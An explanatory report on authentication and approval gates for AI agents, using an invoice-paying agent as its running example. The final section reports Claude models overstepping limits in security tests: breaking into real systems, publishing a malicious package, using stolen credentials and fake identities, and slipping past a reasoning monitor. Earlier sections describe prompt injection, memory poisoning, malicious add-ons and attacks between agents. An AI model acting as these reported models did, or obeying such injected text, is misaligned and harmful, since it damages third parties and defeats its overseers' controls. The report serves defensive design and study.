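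The second mechanism, elicitation, lets a server ask the user for input through the client, which is the part of the harness that communicates over MCP. In form mode, the client shows the user the server's question and returns the answer. Kodathala and colleagues found that the Python SDK passed the server's text to the client unchanged. One test message contained hundreds of invisible characters, and another imitated trusted labels while the tool paid a different account. In a third test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted.

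The SDK still passes on binding because the server keeps the arguments, so the agent cannot change them after the approval. However, the user's answer is not tied to any particular payment, and the question may not describe the payment correctly. A company that uses form mode has to trust the server to describe the payment accurately.

The MCP specification requires servers to use URL mode for sensitive interactions. In this mode, the server provides a web address, the user opens it in a browser, and anything the user enters goes straight to the server. The bank could use its own page to show the supplier's account and the amount, then ask for a passkey. The agent would learn that the manager had agreed to open the page but would not receive the passkey's signature.

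This is the part of MCP best suited to the manager's approval, but it leaves the bank to decide what the page displays, tie the signature to the payment and confirm that the person who opened the link is the manager. The manager should open the page on a phone, not on the agent's computer. The specification recommends that clients limit how often a server can ask, but in the audit the Python SDK set no limit.

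### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a design for approvals, described in architecture decision record (ADR) 0030. Under this design, the toolkit computes a digest of the whole action, and an approval is valid only for that digest. When Kodathala and colleagues changed an action after approval, the toolkit refused to run it. Adding a second recipient in an unexpected field also changed the digest. Each approval worked only once, and a language model's advice could not count as approval at a stage that required a person.

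Kodathala and colleagues considered this the strongest of the outside designs they tested. They found two limits, both consistent with Microsoft's documentation of the design. One is that the toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's format, so three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a program written in another language. That program would reject a valid approval, which is inconvenient but does not let an attacker through. Writing the invoice's amount as text, as Agent Step-Up does, would avoid the problem.

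The design also does nothing to prevent flooding. In the test, the toolkit opened 50 pending requests without blocking any. The company would have to set a limit in the software around the toolkit.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies to purchases, so it can define exactly which details an approval must cover. The user signs a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy. An open mandate sets limits in advance and lets the agent choose a purchase within them.

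The protocol stores an amount as one whole number, so an attacker cannot hide a large payment by adding a negative amount to it. The agent also cannot use a mandate to pay a different merchant or in a different currency. A company would still need a clearer approval card than Google's sample.

A company also has to keep track of what the agent has spent. Suppose the manager signs an open mandate with a total budget of 5,000 euros, and the agent makes two payments of 4,800 euros each. The protocol compares each payment with the budget and with a record of earlier spending that the company's software supplies. If the software does not save that record and add up the payments, both pass, and the agent spends 9,600 euros under a mandate whose signature is still valid.

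The table compares the main arrangements. For the products, it gives the usual settings, which users and administrators can change.

| System | Starting permissions | Approver | Place of the check | What an approval covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading in the working directory and read-only commands | User | Harness | The pending call, or a pattern if the user saves a rule | One call, or until someone removes the rule |
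| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading and most edits in the working directory | Classifier, with the user as a fallback | Harness and a separate model | The call under review | Usually one action |
| Codex | Reading, editing and running commands in the working directory, without network access | User, or a reviewing agent if selected | Operating-system sandbox and harness | The requested action | For an override of auto-review, one retry |
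| LangGraph and Agno | Tools chosen by the developer | Anyone who can resume the run | Agent's own process | Whatever arguments are in the saved work | One use, but a restore can revive it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tools chosen by the developer | Anyone who can resume the run | Agent's own process | One call with fixed arguments | One use, but a restore can revive it |
| MCP scope step-up | Scopes in the current token | Authorization server, which may ask the user | Outside service | A kind of action | Until the token expires |
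| MCP URL mode | Set by the service | User, on the service's page | Outside service | Set by the service | Set by the service |
| ADR 0030 | Set by the company | A person, at stages that require one | Governance toolkit | The exact action | One use |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Purchases within a signed mandate | User | Software that checks the mandate | Details or limits in the mandate | Set by the mandate, with spending tracked by the company |

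## How well approvers judge requests

The finance manager's passkey signature is good evidence of who approved the supplier's payment, but it doesn't show whether the manager checked the account number against the supplier register or tapped "approve" without reading the request. The formal proof for Agent Step-Up assumes that the manager bases the decision on what the approval card shows, and only experiments can show how often people do this.

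Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people can oversee a system effectively only if they know what it can do, can see what it is doing, have control over it and can intervene in time. Users without these abilities risk becoming "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. Signing an approval for a payment could make them easier to blame, because the signature proves whose key was used.

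Researchers studied similar problems in browsers and phones long before agents, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this work. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of a browser warning depends strongly on its design.

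People who approve agents' requests can see so many that they stop examining them, a problem usually called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the same commands on the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

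The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in this table follow from those:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, so they were a poor backup for it. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share of these commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

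The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. The drop looks like fatigue, although Anthropic does not report how it chose when each tester would see the dangerous command. Fatigue can explain only some of the approvals, because testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

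Anthropic also reported that people using Claude Code in their own work approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most commands are safe, so the 97% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Users' settings show more clearly that many people don't want to answer these prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule for shell commands, usually a broad one, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

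### What the test can't show about payments

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that the classifier did better than people. It also did not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands during the experiment, which matters because a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by refusing more commands overall.

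The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command deleted something. They may also have reasonably assumed that a test environment was safe. A developer might be more careful with their own code, or less careful when facing a deadline.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But a model graded the harm, and because users had chosen their own modes, the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

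No tester used a hardware key or a separate device. The manager's request to approve the supplier's payment also differs from the testers' requests in other ways. It might be one of only a few that day, it shows an amount and a payee instead of a shell command, and the money belongs to the manager's own company. Each difference could make people more careful, but the experiment tested none of them. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what share of fraudulent payments the manager would refuse.

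The experiment also gives no reason to think that a passkey would make people read more carefully. Having to use a fingerprint might make the manager pause, but people unlock their phones that way many times a day, so it could easily become a habit. The testers' results early in a session are the closest evidence about people who have seen few prompts, and those results are not encouraging. However, the testers were reviewing routine coding commands, so their results are weak evidence of how people would judge a rare request to send money.

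### What approvers see

Hossain and colleagues tested how the content of a request affects the decision. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each one judge 12 actions proposed by an agent, such as sending a file. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| Approval screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
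|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests but took about twice as long. The difference between the last two screens is uncertain, because only 20 people used each one. The volunteers saw far more harmful requests than a finance manager would, which probably kept them alert. Hossain and colleagues warn that approving out of habit may become the main risk when harmful requests are rare.

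In Yan's study of standing rules, seven of the simulated agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages. People who had to approve every action approved 40% of these. People who had written standing rules approved 67% of the ones their rules referred to them. So the people who saw fewer prompts did not judge them better, but their rules affected which actions they saw, and Yan recruited extra people for their group after random assignment had ended.

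Some of the approvals Yan counted as mistakes may have been what people wanted. For example, among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Although the day was simulated and nobody could lose real money, people refused 60% of the unrequested actions, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. One reason may be that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. The two studies also differed in how common the bad requests were and how harmful they looked.

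### Noticing that an agent is wrong

An approver may also need to notice that the agent has misled them. For *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues recruited 303 people online through Prolific. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

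When people saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem, compared with 20% when a reminder accompanied every answer and 25% when an alert interrupted them at a suspicious answer. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The alert helped most when the answer was easy to check. It raised the share who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task.

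Technical expertise didn't help. With only the disclaimer, 6.8% of technical specialists noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of everyone else. Some people who missed the attack said they trusted the system more because of the warnings, which they took as a sign of good safeguards.

Li and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed deception, not whether they would approve an action, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. They also report three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another, which makes the differences between the warnings less certain.

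More detailed explanations may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

In the first study, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

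The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, correctly judging 39% of the wrong answers. They correctly judged 65% when the summary listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summary designs. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

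The researchers then built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 new people. Participants who caught an error did so in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 77.1%. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident than before, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6.

The groups were very small, and these people checked finished answers to questions rather than approving payments in advance. Even so, the results are another reason to leave an agent's explanation off an approval card, since it might make the manager more confident without improving the decision.

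### Fewer and larger approvals

Many developers often approve actions without close review, even when they review the agent's code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said the same.

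Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after they adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative of developers in general.

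*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. A harness that treats past approvals as evidence of what a user wants could make the problem worse, for example by turning ten hurried approvals into a standing rule.

Poor approval prompts also contribute to bad decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, with some cases involving both.

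One response is to ask people for fewer but larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes systems, including the coding agent Devin, in which users approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they examine them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the related argument that reviewers have limited attention, so asking them too often can reduce safety.

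However, people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security. A developer might prefer a different way to build a feature, so the 39% figure does not show that people would notice a dangerous step. A plan may also leave out important details. For example, "Pay this week's invoices" doesn't list the accounts that will receive the money, and an invoice that the agent reads after the manager approves the plan could change those accounts.

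Larger approvals can also come too late. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment was about efficiency and errors in long tasks, so it doesn't show whether people would catch an attack.

For the accounts agent, a sensible compromise might be to approve each payment run on a single card that lists every payee and amount. The manager would give one approval instead of five, but would have more to check at once. None of these experiments tested whether people notice one altered account number in a list of five.

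### Automated review

The main argument for automated review is that the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did and did not get worse during a session. Language models also did well at judging Agent Step-Up's approval cards. A model can review every action at little cost, which a company cannot expect of its finance manager.

But an automated reviewer is still a model, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of an earlier version of the classifier:

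| Test | Number of actions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

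A classifier meant to replace human approval has a serious weakness because it has to infer what the user wanted. For example, a manager knows whether they meant to pay a supplier, but a classifier can only compare the payment with the information it has, such as an earlier message or the supplier register.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Across two sets of artificial attacks, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic used only one of the sets to make the improvements. On the other set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

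In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off. The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. Other differences between the two settings may explain part of the drop.

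Anthropic considers automated review much safer than running an agent with no permission checks, but arguably worse than having a person carefully review every action. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that such careful review is uncommon for routine commands.

A company could have a model refuse suspicious payment requests before they reach the manager's phone, while still requiring the manager's passkey for every payment. A mistake by the model could then block a legitimate payment but could not authorise a bad one.

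Passing suspicious requests to a person may work less well than refusing them. In Yan's study, an automated reviewer sent all seven unrequested actions to people for approval, and they approved 46%. The prompts described the actions neutrally and didn't include the reviewer's reason for stopping them. Approvers might do better if the prompt included the reason, for example that a supplier's account number had changed since the last invoice, which they could check with one phone call.

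## Attacks that remain after gating

Suppose the gateway works as designed. It pays the supplier only after the finance manager's passkey signs the payment, it pays once, and nobody can change the amount or the account between signing and payment. An attacker can still influence the decision that led to the payment, or look for a way to reach the bank without going through the gateway.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how long an attack takes to have its effect. Chu argues that a control on one part cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a passkey check on payments can't detect a false entry that somebody planted in the agent's memory a week earlier. Seven of the 28 combinations of part and timescale had no published defence, and three of those seven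 had documented attacks. One person did the sorting, so the counts are approximate.

### Misuse inside a valid permission

An agent can misuse a permission without exceeding it. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent with a compiler, which has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates. They propose that an agent is secure only if it meets four conditions:

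- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: sensitive data goes only to places where it is allowed to go.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant text in the material the agent reads does not change its decisions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does what its description says and nothing else.

They argue that these conditions are sufficient by considering what an agent does at each step. It reasons about what it has read, constructs a tool call, or runs one. An attacker can distort the reasoning, make the agent choose the wrong tool or fill in the wrong data, or supply a tool with hidden behaviour. Each of these attacks breaks one of the conditions.

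The manager's approval mainly helps with instruction integrity. If text in an invoice leads the agent to request a payment nobody wanted, the manager can refuse it. The other three conditions can fail even when the manager approves a genuine payment.

Data can leak after the payment, when the agent emails the supplier a confirmation. The agent is allowed to send such emails without approval, and an injected instruction could lead it to include the company's bank balance. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and those permissions don't limit what data the recipient may receive. The published defence labels sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocks calls that would send it to the wrong place. Somebody has to write the rules for every tool, which Qu and colleagues consider impractical where there are many third-party tools.

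Judgment is harder to protect. Suppose the manager asks the agent to compare quotes from three suppliers, and one quote contains a paragraph claiming that experts regard its author as the best in the business. The agent recommends that supplier, and the manager accepts the recommendation and later approves an accurately described payment. The quote contained no instruction, and the agent made no unauthorized call. Qu and colleagues write the condition as:

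`J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)`

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, J is the agent's decision, and δ is added text that should not change a correct answer. The condition requires the agent to reach the same decision with and without δ.

No published method guarantees this. A system can keep untrusted text from influencing which tool the agent uses, but a decision about the quotes has to depend on what they say. Training and filtering make models more resistant but don't rule out the problem. It is also often unclear what counts as irrelevant. For example, a promise of faster delivery matters if it is true. Qu and colleagues accept that the condition is difficult to formalise, but argue that leaving it out would hide a gap.

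Tool integrity fails when a payment add-on pays the supplier and also copies the company's passwords. Effect binding does not prevent this, because the approval covers the call to the tool and not everything the tool's code does afterwards. In a campaign researchers named ClawHavoc, attackers planted malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public collection to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Qu and colleagues also cite an audit of 42,447 add-ons in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, although most of these were presumably mistakes.

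A company can inspect an add-on's code and run it in a sandbox, but inspection can miss disguised behaviour, and a sandbox doesn't stop an add-on from doing harm with the permissions it needs. An add-on that runs inside the gateway would be especially dangerous because it might be able to reach the bank credentials.

Qu and colleagues compared 11 defences with the four conditions and found none that fully met them all. These are some of their ratings, which come from reading the designs and not from attacking them:

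| Defence | How it works | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request and tracks data | Full | Full | None | None |
| PromptArmor | Has a model remove injected text | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield | Has a model compare each call with the user's goal | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw in a sandbox | None | None | None | Partial |
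| IronClaw | Isolates tools, filters text and limits permissions | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Even a "full" rating depends on what the user asked for. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Text added to the message replaced her ID with an attacker's. CaMeL followed the correct sequence of steps but gave the attacker access.

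The two papers may not really disagree. The owner told the agent to take the ID from a message, so a policy that rejected IDs from messages would block both the request and the attack, and any policy that allowed the request would also allow the attack. The accounts agent has the same problem if the manager tells it to pay whatever account is printed on an invoice.

### Harm composed of permitted calls

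In some attacks, no single call looks wrong. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. An injected instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user allowed that tool and that recipient, and the file has an ordinary name, but sending it would break the user's instruction to share only the totals.

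Effect binding ensures that the agent sends exactly this file to this auditor, but it doesn't show the approver where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL) to supply that history. The ledger produced the screen organised around consequences in their study of 80 volunteers, and it can also block actions without prompting anyone.

CCL records the tool calls that the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent creates a file, CCL gives it the combined ancestry of everything that went into it:

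`ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ …`

This rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps an input in the ancestry even if the agent copied nothing from it. The rule isn't enough on its own, since a legitimate file of totals also comes from the invoice rows, so CCL must also take into account how the agent derived the file.

Before an important action, CCL computes the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps and compares it with the user's restrictions. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if the history is incomplete, "unknown". The approval screen quotes the user's restriction, gives the exact action, and states in one sentence what the action would do given the earlier steps. The approver can open the records behind that sentence, but the screen does not show CCL's result, so the approver has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

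The evidence that this screen improves decisions is fairly weak. After statistical adjustment, volunteers who used it approved unsafe actions at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower than those who saw the same facts in time order. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the true difference could be zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either screen. A summary should help most in these cases, but 30 decisions are too few to show whether it does.

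The results are stronger when CCL blocks actions itself. Hossain and colleagues ran two small open-weight models on simulated office tasks. In one setting the software approved every action, and in the other it refused any action CCL marked as a violation or unknown.

| Model | CCL blocking | Attack runs with an unauthorized effect | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
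| Llama 3.1 8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The comparison makes CCL look somewhat better than it is, because an approver who accepts everything is the worst possible alternative. The 120 attack runs also came from only 24 basic scenarios. Still, CCL prevented most of the harm with little disruption to ordinary work, and the median check took 24 milliseconds.

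In a separate test, CCL detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 16 when Hossain and colleagues removed its record of those steps, and 48 when they removed only the links between files.

CCL did worse against attacks adapted to it in advance. It detected 60 of the 80 violations, and the number of attack runs with an unauthorized effect rose from 6 to 12. When some events were missing from its records, it detected 51. It also blocked actions with an unknown history, so the agent then completed only 76.7% of ordinary tasks. This is a serious limit for a company whose email, bank and accounting software come from different suppliers, because CCL may not be able to record events in all of them.

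Some combinations extend over weeks. An agent with long-term memory may store a false statement from a document and act on it in an unrelated session. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and planted entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time, though that figure doesn't measure later harm. A planted entry remains after a permission expires and is still there when the next one begins. Qu and colleagues would require labels on sensitive data to persist across sessions, but those labels are meant to prevent leaks, not to identify false statements. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so it is hard to know how well any defence against them works.

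### Privilege passed between agents

An agent without a permission may be able to persuade one that has it. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a search agent from an outside developer and a trusted agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent could not open the door, but it had hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to open it. The lock agent complied using its own permission, which makes it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The attack can also start with a trusted search agent that reads a malicious web page.

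Rules that narrow a token at each handover do not help here, because the search agent sends only a message and never hands over a token. The attack violates the assumption that a request from another agent in the same system comes from the user.

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, tracks how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Agents and databases have simpler labels. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to the call with a list of rules. The rule that protects the door is, in simplified form:

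`unverified agent → any steps → tool above low sensitivity: deny`

The rule covers any number of steps in between, so sending the request through the lock agent does not avoid it. A similar rule covers sensitive calls that follow text from an untrusted outside source.

SEAgent stopped every attack in tests on two public benchmarks. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.82% of the time against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT. In an extended version of InjecAgent, attackers placed instructions in a database that the agent consulted. Without protection, these attacks succeeded between 50% and 80% of the time, depending on the kind of harm.

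There is much less evidence on attacks between agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them, so they showed only that SEAgent blocks the attack on the smart lock, without reporting a success rate. They also measured how well groups of agents performed ordinary tasks, but with no labels or rules in force, so those results don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation.

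With a single agent, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two ordinary tasks in one test. In another, which used SEAgent's memory component, the protected agent averaged 68.3% correct tool calls, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent.

The accounts agent would probably have more trouble. It reads an invoice from outside the company and then makes a payment, and SEAgent's rule against injected text forbids that sequence. The company could change the rule from "deny" to "ask" and send the question to the manager's phone. It would also need to change the default, because SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule.

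SEAgent's guarantees depend on correct labels and on tools that behave as described. It cannot protect against the malicious add-ons that Qu and colleagues describe, and one tool with the wrong sensitivity label could leave a path open to attack.

### Compromise of the trusted parts

A design's trusted computing base is the set of parts its security depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that in conventional systems these parts behave predictably, so engineers can prove properties of them. Moving the payment check from the model to a gateway restores that advantage, but it also makes the gateway a more attractive target.

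An attacker who controls the gateway can make payments without the manager's passkey if the bank accepts any payment that carries the gateway's credentials. To prevent this, the bank would have to verify the manager's signature itself or request a separate approval, as European banks often must. Otherwise, the company can only find the fraud afterwards, by comparing its bank statements with signed approvals stored where the gateway cannot alter them.

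An agent may also be able to tamper with the check if both run on the same computer. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 real attacks on agents and listed the security principles that each one violated. One attack on Amp, a coding agent, allowed arbitrary commands to run, and they classified it as a failure to protect trusted parts from tampering. Running the check on a separate machine avoids this problem, as long as the agent has no login there.

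Stolen tokens break the assumption that whoever presents a token is its rightful holder. The malicious OpenClaw add-ons took saved browser data and login keys as well as passwords. A thief who stole the manager's browser session with the gateway might be able to see pending payments but could not approve one without the passkey. A stolen payment token is more dangerous, although one that covers a single payment and expires in minutes is of little use to a thief. Tying the token to a private key also helps, unless the thief can use that key on the same computer.

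Weak enrolment or recovery can undo a strong login. The company has to check a person's identity when they first register a passkey, and again whenever they lose a phone and need a new passkey. If the gateway emails a recovery link, anyone who can read the manager's inbox can register a new passkey. An accounts agent may well have access to that inbox, because invoices arrive there.

The recovery route therefore has to be out-of-band too. The manager could register a spare hardware key in advance and keep it in a safe. If both keys are gone, a colleague could confirm the manager's identity in person. The gateway could then notify other staff and wait a day before accepting the new key, which is inconvenient but gives somebody time to object.

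An approval link can also reach the wrong person. Suppose the gateway sends the manager a link and the manager forwards it to an assistant who has their own passkey. If the page accepts any employee's passkey, the assistant can approve the payment. The page must check that the person who signed in is the approver named in the request.

In a more deceptive version, an attacker starts a request and gets the manager to complete it. The page is genuine and the manager is the right person, so the passkey works normally, but the resulting permission goes to the attacker's session. The design assumes that whoever approves a request also started it or knows who did. The page should show which agent and session made the request, and the gateway should give the permission only to that session. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) avoids links that people can forward, because the request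 names the approver from the start, but the manager must still recognise a request they did not expect.

### Routes around the gate

A gate protects the bank account only if every payment has to pass through it, a requirement engineers call complete mediation. The accounts agent might bypass the gate by finding the bank password in an old spreadsheet or by using an expenses system that can also pay people. It might also be able to change a supplier's account number in the supplier register. The gateway would then ask the manager to approve a payment to the altered account. The approval card would show that account number correctly, but the manager is unlikely to know the original by heart.

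Complete mediation is especially difficult for agents that operate a browser, because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish a payment from a search. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Every payment made through the site produces such a message, whichever buttons the agent pressed. The website's operators have to explain what its messages mean.

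Several incidents in 2026 show what capable models can do when an unintended route is open. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had left the models with internet access, although their prompts stated that they had none. Anthropic had found three of the cases by July in a review of 141,006 test runs, and found the fourth in August.

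The four cases involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human intervention. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

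These cases are good evidence that a sentence in a prompt does not create a boundary. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. No gateway required a person to approve the models' actions, so the cases provide little evidence about authentication gates. The models were also instructed to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the rates are of little use in predicting how an agent that pays invoices would behave.

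The database accepted the stolen credentials from a program that had no right to use them. A check requiring a person's fresh signature might have prevented this, but only if it protected the database itself. A passkey on the test environment's own tools would not have blocked a route that the environment's builders did not know about.

Anthropic found in tests that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because it wrongly judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. An approver can make the same mistake by trusting an agent's explanation of a payment.

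The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5, but had connected the model to the internet on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub.

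This matters for any approval process that relies on names. If a company requires two reviewers and anyone can create a reviewer's account, an agent could in principle act as both. The incident does not show that a model can register a passkey in a known employee's name, which is much harder when the company checks identity in person.

Newer models appear to misuse such openings less often. When tested in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

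The drop is large, but 3.1% is still too high to rely on the model alone. If each opening carried that risk independently, an agent that came across 22 of them would have about an even chance of using at least one. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

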